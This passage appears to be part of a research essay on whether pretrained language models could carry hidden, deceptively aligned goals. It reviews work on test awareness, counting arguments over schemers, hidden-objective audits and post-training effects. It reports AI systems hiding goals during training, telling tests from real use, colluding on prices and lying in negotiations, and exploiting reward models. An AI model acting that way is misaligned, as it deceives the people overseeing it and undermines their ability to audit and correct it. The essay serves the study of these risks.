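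A general tendency to write happy endings would produce the same result, so the researchers would also have to change who the hero is, for example by telling the story from Linda's side, with David as the obstacle. If the extra success now went to Linda, the model would be favoring whoever the story treats as its hero. It would make sense to say that the model had a goal of helping David only if he kept his advantage, both in this story and in others that had nothing to do with jobs.

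## Whether a hidden goal could escape the tests

The preference tests described so far compare what a base model writes with what real writers would write. A deceptively aligned network might show no difference. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, points out that behavior in training can't distinguish such a network from an honest one, because the deceptive network is trying to behave well in training. A document about a coin toss looks like any other training text, so the deceptive network would also give each side 50%. How much this matters depends on how likely pretraining is to produce such a network, and on whether anything other than its output could reveal it.

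### What deception requires

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues used an agent in a 3×3 grid to explain why a model might hide its goal during training. Training rewards the agent for reaching the top left corner, but its own objective is to reach the top right corner as often as possible. The agent knows this, and also knows that it will make five runs and that training can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to the top right on the first run, training replaces its objective and it gets there only once. If it goes to the top left on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach the top right on the other three.

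They concluded that deceptive alignment needs three conditions:

1. The network's objective extends across parameter updates, so that what a later version of the network does matters to it.
2. The network can model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The network expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

A network might hide its objective during training to protect it from being changed and act on it later. It has no reason to do this if the objective doesn't extend across updates, if the network doesn't know that training selects on its behavior, or if it expects training to last forever. In any of these cases, it will act on the objective during training. For a base model, that means predicting some text badly, which training pushes against.

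Pretraining does little to encourage objectives that extend across updates. Hubinger and colleagues thought such objectives were most plausible where the task requires them, for example where an agent's actions have permanent consequences from one episode to the next. A base model's prediction for one document does not change the next document, so having an objective about later documents never lowers the loss.

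Hubinger's 2022 talk describes how such an objective might arise anyway. Suppose a network has learned what training selects for, but a crude early goal, such as collecting gold coins, keeps it from fully using that knowledge. If gradient descent changes the goal from "coins now" to "coins forever", the network infers that doing well in training for now serves its goal, and its performance immediately becomes as good as its understanding allows. This requires a large gap between how well the network represents the training objective and how well it pursues it, and that gap should be small for an objective as simple as next-token prediction.

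The expectation that training will end is easier to acquire, since the web has many descriptions of companies training models and then releasing them. But to use this knowledge, the network has to detect from the text it is given that training is over. If it wrongly concluded this for one training document in a million, it would act on its own goal a thousand times over a billion documents, and each time training would push against whatever caused the mistake. A network that could never tell the difference would have to keep predicting text after release as it did in training, so its goal would have no effect.

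### What base models can tell about their situation

Knowing about the training process is the condition researchers can investigate most directly. A base model picks up general knowledge of machine learning from text, but to deceive, it would also have to connect that knowledge with the computation it is currently running.

Recognizing a test is a related ability. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed the average difference in activations between the prompts in 16 short pairs, where one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used this difference to sort real conversations with chatbots from questions in a test of honesty. In six post-trained models, the best layer correctly ranked a random pair, one prompt of each kind, more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

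Heidari and colleagues repeated the experiment at each training stage of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt, though less well than their successors, but they almost never mentioned being tested. A judge model found hints of test awareness in 0.5% of the smaller base model's continuations and 0.9% of the larger one's, compared with 3.2% and 6.1% after all post-training. Most hints in the post-trained models were weak or ambiguous. The base models produced explicit hints slightly more often, though still in only about one continuation in 200, and a base model that mentions a test may just be continuing a document about one.

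Even the internal signal may reflect a prompt's format rather than its purpose. A benchmark question looks different from a casual request, and a network has to detect such differences to predict what comes next. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tried to separate format from purpose. Its standard probe classified more than 94% of deployment prompts in a benchmark format as evaluations, and it missed evaluations written in a casual style. Heidari and colleagues built their probe differently, so the criticism may not fully apply to it, but they too compared prompts that differ in both format and purpose.

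A network might also detect training without any clue in the text. Some developers use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's activations during training but not afterward. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence was affected. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B answered correctly more often than chance, and every later version exceeded 95%. The models also did well on easy questions about the sentences at the same levels of disturbance, so they weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

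Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to recognize training this way. The experiment shows only that a base model can locate a disturbance when a question directs it to look for one. Many developers also no longer use dropout, so their models wouldn't have this clue. For a network trained entirely with dropout, the disturbance would be normal, and the network would have to detect its absence instead.

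Base models do worse at telling whether their activations were changed at all. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests in which researchers added a representation of a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. The base version of Gemma 3 27B said yes about 40% of the time when a concept had been injected and 42% of the time when none had. OLMo 3.1 32B stopped reporting injected thoughts that weren't there only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers also traced the circuit behind successful detection in the post-trained Gemma model and found that the base model lacked it.

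These results can be partly reconciled because the tests differed. A model can choose between two sentences by comparing them, but a yes-or-no question requires it to report on itself. A base model instead continues the text as a dialogue in which a speaker gives a report. The base Gemma model may have carried information about the injected concept that its answers didn't express. None of these experiments found a base model that knew it was being trained, but they did find some of the abilities such knowledge would require, mostly in weaker form than in post-trained models.

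### Counting the goals that would pass

Behavior in training doesn't distinguish honest networks from deceptive ones, so much of the argument over how likely deception is concerns which kind gradient descent tends to find. In his talk, Hubinger uses an analogy from another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, about a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says. Blaise Pascal follows it because he fears punishment, and he would do so whatever else he cared about. Almost any long-term goal gives a reason to obey for now, so there are many possible Pascals but only one way to have exactly God's values.

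Joe Carlsmith made a similar argument in a 2023 report about "schemers", AIs that do well in training in order to gain power later. He argued that honest models need fairly specific goals to score well, while schemers can have almost any goal, so in a sense there are more possible schemers. He prefers a looser argument that scheming could arise in many ways, and that the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is some reason to think training avoids them all.

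Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning predicts something false. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting those 992 right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}$$

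This number has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of the functions counted give wrong answers to almost every new problem. Judging only by how many functions there are of each kind, we would expect the network to have learned one of those, but in practice networks do learn to add.

Networks that fail on new cases aren't hard to build. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained image classifiers to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These classifiers scored below 53% on new images, where guessing would score 50%, although their weights were close to those of a normal network that scored 98.5%. Ordinary training avoids these bad solutions even when they are nearby. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possible outcomes of training doesn't show which one it will find unless there is also a reason to treat them as equally likely.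 They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1%.

Carlsmith replied that training's avoidance of memorization is evidence about scheming only if whatever causes it also works against schemers. Belrose and Pope would have to say what that property is, and Carlsmith noted that an obvious candidate, a bias toward simple solutions, might favor schemers. He illustrated his reply with a man called Bob, who eats out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it is reasonable to suspect that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he plays golf, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, doesn't change this much.

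Hubinger's answer was that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. They counted input-output tables, but he counts programs, and gives a short program more weight because many longer ones merely add irrelevant material to it. On this count, learning to add beats memorizing. To apply it to goals, suppose that specifying the intended goal takes *a* bits, while specifying only that a goal is long-term takes *l* bits, with the details left open. The ratio of the weights is then

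$$\frac{\text{all long-term goals}}{\text{the intended goal}}=\frac{2^{-l}}{2^{-a}}=2^{\,a-l}$$

If *a* is 20 and *l* is 15, long-term goals together have 32 times the weight of the intended goal. This holds even if each long-term goal takes 25 bits and so has only 1/32 of the intended goal's weight, because there are 1,024 of them.

The same formula gives the opposite result for a goal that is easy to specify. If "predict the next token" takes 5 bits and *l* is still 15, long-term goals have about a thousandth of its weight. This puts numbers on the 2023 argument that prediction is a simple goal. The result depends on how many bits the network needs to specify which data source it is predicting, since another 15 bits would bring back the factor of 32 in favor of long-term goals. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that this sensitivity is absurd, because it would imply that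 collecting every page linked from popular Reddit posts makes deception much less likely than collecting data by a messier rule.

Belrose also saw no reason why a count of programs should describe neural networks. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a probability from the formula, because nobody knows how to measure *a* or *l* in a real network. Hubinger's calculation shows that the counting argument need not predict memorization, but the argument is still far from giving a probability.

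The two sides disagree mainly about systems trained well beyond pretraining, so their dispute is less relevant to base models. Hubinger wrote in the same discussion that he considers deceptive alignment "unlikely (though certainly not impossible)" in models with pretraining only. Carlsmith said that his probability applied to goal-directed models trained on varied tasks with long horizons, though some of his arguments could in principle extend to pretraining.

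### What deception would cost a predictor

A deceptive network has to work out that accurate prediction serves its real goal before it predicts, a step that an honest predictor doesn't need. Hubinger accepts that this extra reasoning makes deceptive networks slower, even if they are simpler to specify. In a transformer, the reasoning would also compete with prediction for the limited computation at each token. A network that skipped it and pursued its other goal directly would predict less accurately, as Hubinger and colleagues note in *Conditioning Predictive Models*.

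Belrose and Pope give further reasons to expect honest predictors. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which are badly suited to long chains of if-then reasoning. Deep networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually with the input, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior abruptly at a subtle sign that it is safe. An all-purpose planner that training could give any goal would be wasteful, because it would have to retain information that matters only for goals it doesn't have.

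They also doubt that an inner objective would lead a network to pursue a goal coherently. Their example is a hospital system that generates many treatment plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that with more search, the system would find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever without operating, rather than begin to blackmail the hospital's managers. The example is plausible for a classifier trained on past cases, but less so for a network with a detailed model of the world that it could use to evaluate plans.

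The more extra computation deception takes, the more that helps guard against it. A network that had learned to predict normally unless something unusual appeared wouldn't need to reconsider its whole strategy at every token. Hubinger also expects the disadvantage to shrink as developers build larger models with more computation to spare.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a goal that never affects predictions could "crystallize", since changing it would not reduce the loss. But training would not actively preserve such a goal either. They allowed for random drift and for pressure toward simpler networks, both of which could gradually remove it. In the 2024 discussion, Hubinger cited Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments, in which deceptive reasoning faded from small models under further training but persisted in large ones. Researchers had deliberately trained that reasoning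 into the models, so the result bears on whether a deceptive goal would last but doesn't show whether pretraining would create one.

### Searching for a goal that somebody planted

Researchers can test how well auditors detect a hidden objective by creating one and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. A team at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks did this in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained an assistant to do whatever it believed the reward models used in post-training would score highly, including things users wouldn't want, such as adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes. Four teams then investigated the assistant, and the three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts and read its replies, did not.

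Three successes out of three is encouraging, but it gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If full access revealed such an objective only 37% of the time, all three teams would still succeed about one time in 20. The teams also knew there was something to find, and some of them searched the training data, which contained documents about the flaws the assistant had learned to exploit. There would be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident in pretraining.

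Asking the model takes less work, but it doesn't always work well. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that models can sometimes, but not reliably, describe behaviors they acquired in fine-tuning, and it presents a way to train them to do this better across a wide range of behaviors. The paper doesn't settle whether this is introspection in the strict sense. A model's denial can also reflect what it has learned to say about itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, researchers removed the direction that produces refusals from the activations of post-trained Gemma 3 27B. The model then detected concepts injected into its activations 63.8% of the time, up from 10.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%.

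Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of a base model. Researchers could continue a base model's pretraining so that it slightly favored one outcome, such as the success of a certain company, in every kind of document. They could then give auditors this model and a copy of the original, without saying which was which, and measure how often the auditors found the real preference and how often they reported one that wasn't there. Self-reports would be of little use to the auditors, since a base model asked about its goals writes an answer for whichever character the text implies.

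A planted preference of this kind would be visible, but a goal that acts only on a rare cue is much harder to find by sampling. If such a goal affects one document in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents will miss it about 90% of the time. A sample of 30,000 lowers the chance of missing it to 5%, but only if the cue can occur in a test. No amount of sampling would reveal a goal that acts only in real use and can tell real use from a test.

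### How much a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often the test would have caught a hidden goal if there had been one. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden goal before the test, *s* the chance that the test detects one, and *f* the chance of a false alarm. After a clean result, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

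Published starting probabilities vary widely and mostly concern other systems. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton gives less than 1% for transformative AI, while Hubinger said in a 2022 talk that deception is the default outcome of training on complicated goals. The table therefore uses three illustrative values of *p*. It also assumes that the tests produce no false alarms.

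| Chance of detecting a goal (*s*) | Starting at 1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.2% |

If a test would usually miss a hidden goal, passing it barely lowers the probability that a model has one. Running more tests helps if they miss goals independently. For example, if each test detects 20% of hidden goals, passing ten of them would lower a 5% probability to about 0.6%. But tests of a model's output don't miss goals independently, because a deceptively aligned network could pass them all.

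For example, the initial 5% could consist of a 4% chance of an open goal, which affects ordinary text, and a 1% chance of a concealed one. If a thorough set of output tests detects 95% of open goals and no concealed ones, a clean result lowers the chance of an open goal to about 0.2% and leaves the chance of a concealed goal at about 1%. The total falls by about three-quarters, but concealed goals now make up five-sixths of what remains, and further tests of the same kind cannot bring the total below 1%.

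Evidence about concealed goals has to come from elsewhere, such as measurements inside the network or a demonstration that base models don't meet one of the conditions for deception. In this example, if an internal test that catches only half of concealed goals found nothing, their probability would fall to about 0.5%, which is lower than any number of additional coin tosses could bring it. But nobody has measured how often such a test works on a base model, so any value of *s* is currently a guess.

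## What later training adds

In pretraining, a network that gives David a 0.9 chance of getting the job, when he gets it half the time, has a higher loss than a network that gives him 0.5. But if a developer lets the network write the story and rewards it whenever David gets the job, the network that gives him 0.9 gets more reward. Hubinger and colleagues mostly had this second kind of training, reinforcement learning, in mind in 2019, so their arguments could fail for base models and still hold for the assistants and agents that developers build from them.

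### Rewarding the whole text

In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the network writes a complete text *y*, receives a reward *R*(*y*), and the algorithm moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

The same reward multiplies the term for every token, so if the story ends well for David, its first word becomes more likely along with its last. A word can therefore gain probability because of what it led to. Pretraining can't do this, because the network doesn't write the text it's trained on.

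Developers usually limit how far the model can move. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that training starts from the base model and keeps the new model close to it, so that its language does not drift. A common method subtracts a penalty for divergence from the base model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

$$p^{*}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

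where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If David wins in half of the base model's stories, and winning earns 2.2β more reward than losing, he wins in 90% of the new model's stories. With an advantage of 10β, a behavior that the base model shows once in a thousand texts rises to 96%. Staying close to a goal-neutral base model is therefore little protection against acquiring a preference.

The formula also describes how a model could acquire a goal without training building a new agent, since *p*\* is the base model's own distribution, weighted toward whatever earned reward. Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this idea, in which each training example is evidence about who is writing and the network remains a predictor throughout. They think this version is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

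### Agents with nobody to imitate

Game-playing networks show that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without a human character to copy. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which networks with random starting weights reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. The networks improved by playing, guided only by wins and losses. Because they weren't trained on text, their pursuit of victory can't come from a character absorbed from it.

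This shows that nonhuman agency is possible, although programmers supplied part of it by writing the tree search. It is weaker evidence about language models, which begin reinforcement learning with thousands of characters who can already pursue goals. Marks and colleagues expect training to adapt those characters instead of growing a separate agent, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into several kinds of limb. Nearly all post-training consists of conversations, and it rewards behavior that a knowledgeable, helpful person might show, so an existing character is already close to what developers want. Marks and colleagues are less sure what would happen if developers trained models on jobs no person does, such as directly running hundreds of factories.

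Assistants act as if they have goals. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions to maximize profit, and it colluded with other sellers on prices and lied in negotiations. It is harder to say whose goals these are. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer post, leaves open whether post-training adds goals "beyond plausible text generation" and agency separate from the characters the model plays.

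### Operating systems, routers and shoggoths

Marks and colleagues describe an "operating system view", in which the network has no goals of its own before or after post-training. In this view, all goals belong to characters such as the assistant, which the network runs roughly as a computer runs a program. In a relaxed version, there can be small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking, but these don't amount to agency.

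The masked shoggoth view takes its name from a popular cartoon of a tentacled monster holding a friendly mask. In this view, the network has its own aims and plays the assistant only because doing so serves them. Knowing the assistant's character would not be enough to predict the system's behavior, because the network might stop playing the assistant in an unfamiliar situation.

The router view falls between these two. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn several characters with different interests, continually estimate the chance that the user is getting bored, and switch characters when that chance gets too high. For example, a historian might talk about Rome until the user's replies get short, then a comedian takes over, then someone who enjoys an argument. If each of the three bores half of all users, independently of the others, one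 character alone loses half the users, while the switching system loses one in eight. The system reliably keeps users online even though none of the characters has that goal.

The router can be very simple. Like Demski's thermostat, it can steer toward an outcome without comparing plans, so it may have a preference in the behavioral sense without being a mesa-optimizer. Marks and colleagues expect its aim to be easy to guess from the training objective and to generalize poorly to situations unlike training. They added in the comments on the post that these views are points on a spectrum, so the router could also be more sophisticated.

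A router could also deceive without any character lying. Imagine a network that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A detector that looks for a character's intention to deceive might catch Alice but miss the switch to Bob, and one commenter proposed testing this.

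Trouble could also come from the story the network is predicting. That story might be about a helpful assistant who slowly becomes corrupt, even though the assistant has no such plan at the start.

These views differ on what post-training adds. In a footnote, Marks and colleagues mention the more extreme position that even the base model is an agent that uses its predictions for its own ends. They set this position aside without arguing against it, so their case against shoggoths doesn't address whether pretraining produces a hidden goal.

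### What assistants write outside a chat

If an assistant's network had strong aims of its own, they should sometimes show even when it isn't prompted to write as the assistant. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. It continued with closing brackets and Python 3 settings rather than a poem, as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models generally behave much like base models in such cases, and count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view. This is reasonable evidence against an aim that affects everything the network writes, but much weaker evidence against one that rarely applies.

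There are exceptions. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that promised instructions for making anthrax and had no user or assistant in it. The model changed the subject every time, whereas a pure predictor would sometimes have continued with the instructions. The same model also favored its preferred tasks in the coin-toss experiment, where it was predicting the user's words, so post-training had changed more than its predictions of the assistant's words.

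Each view can explain these observations. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has absorbed the assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the assistant's traits have leaked into other characters. Or perhaps the network has learned to expect stories in which things go the way the assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations favor any one view by much, and that seems right. The refusals rule out the idea that the post-trained model only predicts, but they don't show where the preference lies.

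Better evidence that characters matter comes from training with odd side effects. Researchers trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world when responding on unrelated subjects. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training may have taught the network to play a malicious character. Training on the same answers no longer had this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, which is hard to explain if training only strengthens the behavior it rewards.

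A commenter objected that the theory would have explained the opposite result just as easily, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. Marks and colleagues replied that what matters is whether malice became more common than it was before the training. They also cited a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds and then claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The commenter granted that this example was harder to explain away. The objection still has some force for insecure code, because nobody recorded the prediction beforehand.

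### How much of an assistant is new

The less post-training adds to a model, the less likely it is to create a new agent. One influential view holds that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's rare successes common. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of post-training, describes the main evidence: models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the base models often catch up when each gets many. For instance, a base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The paper warns against treating success rates over many attempts as a perfect measure of what a model can reason through.

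Researchers have also tried to turn base models into reasoning models without changing their weights. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) adds signals for different kinds of reasoning step to a base model's activations, with a separate rule for when to use each. This recovered about 76% of the performance of four models trained with reinforcement learning on math problems, but far less for models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. One would expect the opposite if reinforcement learning were the stage that added something foreign to the base model.

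Other results show later training adding new abilities. Marks and colleagues cite small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) pretrained a model on problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then tested it on problems that took up to 20, where the base model almost always failed. It found that reinforcement learning produces new combinations of skills under some conditions and only amplifies old skills under others.

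Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for additions inside the network. They used a crosscoder, a tool that learns one dictionary of features for two models, and gives each feature a direction in the activations of each. If a feature's direction has length *c* in the chat model and *b* in the base model, its score is

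$$\Delta=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{c-b}{\max(c,b)}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means the feature matters equally to both. Minder and colleagues called a feature chat-only if it scored at least 0.9, which requires *b* to be no more than a fifth of *c*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that 134 of 73,728 features, or about 0.2%, were chat-only. An earlier method had flagged 3,176, but two-thirds of these were also in the base model. When they compared a reasoning model with a version that had received further reinforcement learning, they found no new features.

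The chat-only features respond to inputs such as harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's feelings. About 40% of them activate mostly on the markers that separate the speakers. None of the chat-only features described looks like a goal for how the world should be.

But a small share of features can have a large effect. The 1,588 features most specific to the chat model, about 2% of the dictionary, closed half the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a reply. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) traces a model's use of software tools to one feature. The base model got 0% of its tool calls right, and the version trained with reinforcement learning got 19%.

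*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also found that most features are shared with the base model, whether the later training used examples or rewards. The rare model-specific features differed between the two methods. Minder and colleagues examined only the middle layer of small models, and their dictionary missed much of what separates the models over a full reply. Their method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the network uses in new situations. A router could consist almost entirely of old features with new triggers, so the low count of new features is better evidence against a large new agent than against a simple new preference.

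### Are base models more myopic?

Some alignment researchers regretted that developers had used reinforcement learning on language models. They argued that base models were myopic, in that they optimized only the next token, and that training on human feedback had destroyed this valuable property and made deception possible.

A researcher who had worked on the method disagreed, arguing that a model that optimizes a whole reply is still harmless in this respect if it optimizes for nothing beyond that reply. In the researcher's view, the danger was deceptive alignment, and a deceptive system could also predict tokens accurately as a means to its goal, so base models were no more myopic than other models in the sense that matters for deception. Another participant pointed out that pretraining teaches a network to imitate people who plan ahead, which might make the network plan ahead too. A third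 refused to call base models myopic agents on the grounds that they weren't agents.

Much of this dispute comes from using one word for both a preference about how a text ends and a goal that outlasts the document or episode. Reinforcement learning makes the preference much easier to acquire because its update formula credits early tokens with later results, which pretraining does not do. Neither method directly rewards the longer-lasting goal, which deception would need. The gap between the two methods should widen as episodes get longer, because an agent that works on one task for days has more to gain from planning far ahead.

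Experiments have not settled how far-sighted post-trained models are. *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* reports that InstructGPT noticeably steered away from toxic content. As the discussion under it acknowledges, a prompt that calls for an inoffensive assistant would produce the same behavior in a myopic model. The model could also be avoiding each offensive word as it comes up. A better test would offer two harmless next words that are equally common in real text, one of which usually leads to an insult several sentences later. A model that only filters offensive words would give the two equal probability, while one that had learned to avoid the insult in advance would favor the word less likely to lead to it.

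*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained with human feedback were significantly worse than their base models at predicting text, even text resembling their feedback data. Further training on prediction did not fully close the gap. One would expect this if the models had acquired preferences, but a habit of writing in one style would also make their predictions worse, so the result alone doesn't show that they prefer any outcome.

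### Wrong goals or no goal

When a capable model misbehaves, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or no consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models the same question many times and splitting the error into parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 5 half the time and 9 the other half has the same average but a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31. Consistent pursuit of a wrong goal should look like the first model.

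Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all post-trained, on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when comparing long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

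In an experiment directly relevant to pretraining, they trained small transformers, using only next-token prediction, to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. This is close to Janus's case of a simulator trained on only one goal-seeking agent. When run on their own output, the networks moved toward the target. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

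The paper also states that language models before reinforcement learning are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". The study assumes this and tested no ordinary base models. Hägele and colleagues support the assumption by arguing that almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed objective. This counting argument has the same weakness that Belrose and Pope found in the one for scheming, which is that counting the possibilities of each kind doesn't show which kind training produces.

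Low bias on these tests is also only limited evidence against hidden goals. A deceptively aligned model would answer exam questions correctly, so there would be no error to measure. And the researchers chose tasks where the reward matched what people wanted. They worry that when the two differ, as with an assistant rewarded for engagement, the mismatch will cause most of the error as models improve, because other sources of error shrink.

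### When pretraining includes agents

Developers have been erasing the clear distinction between base models and later training that all these comparisons assume. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* notes that midtraining and better data mixtures are making base models more flexible. Some of the new data is meant to shape the model's character. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to pretraining or midtraining, as Tice and colleagues did in their experiments, and say that Anthropic has already used such data in midtraining.

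Records of AI agents at work raise a different problem, because developers may keep only the successful ones. Suppose that half of the agents repairing a program run its tests first, and that 30% of these succeed, compared with 10% of the others. Among the successful records, 75% begin with the tests. A network that predicts those records accurately will favor running the tests, because that step tends to lead to success, although it has never received a reward. In general, the filtered records follow

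$$p(y\mid\text{success})=\frac{p(y)\,p(\text{success}\mid y)}{p(\text{success})}$$

which has the same form as the result of reinforcement learning with a penalty, with the chance of success in place of the exponential of the reward.

The network is still predicting fixed documents, so the argument that pretraining doesn't reward it for changing them holds. The argument from incompatible goals is weaker here, because the agents in these records all want the program to work.

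Filtering records for success could even bias a model's predictions of a coin toss. If an agent won 80% of the time when a fair coin landed heads and 20% of the time when it landed tails, 80% of the successful records would contain heads. A base model trained on enough records like these might learn to predict tosses that favor the agent, and would look as if it wanted the agent to win.
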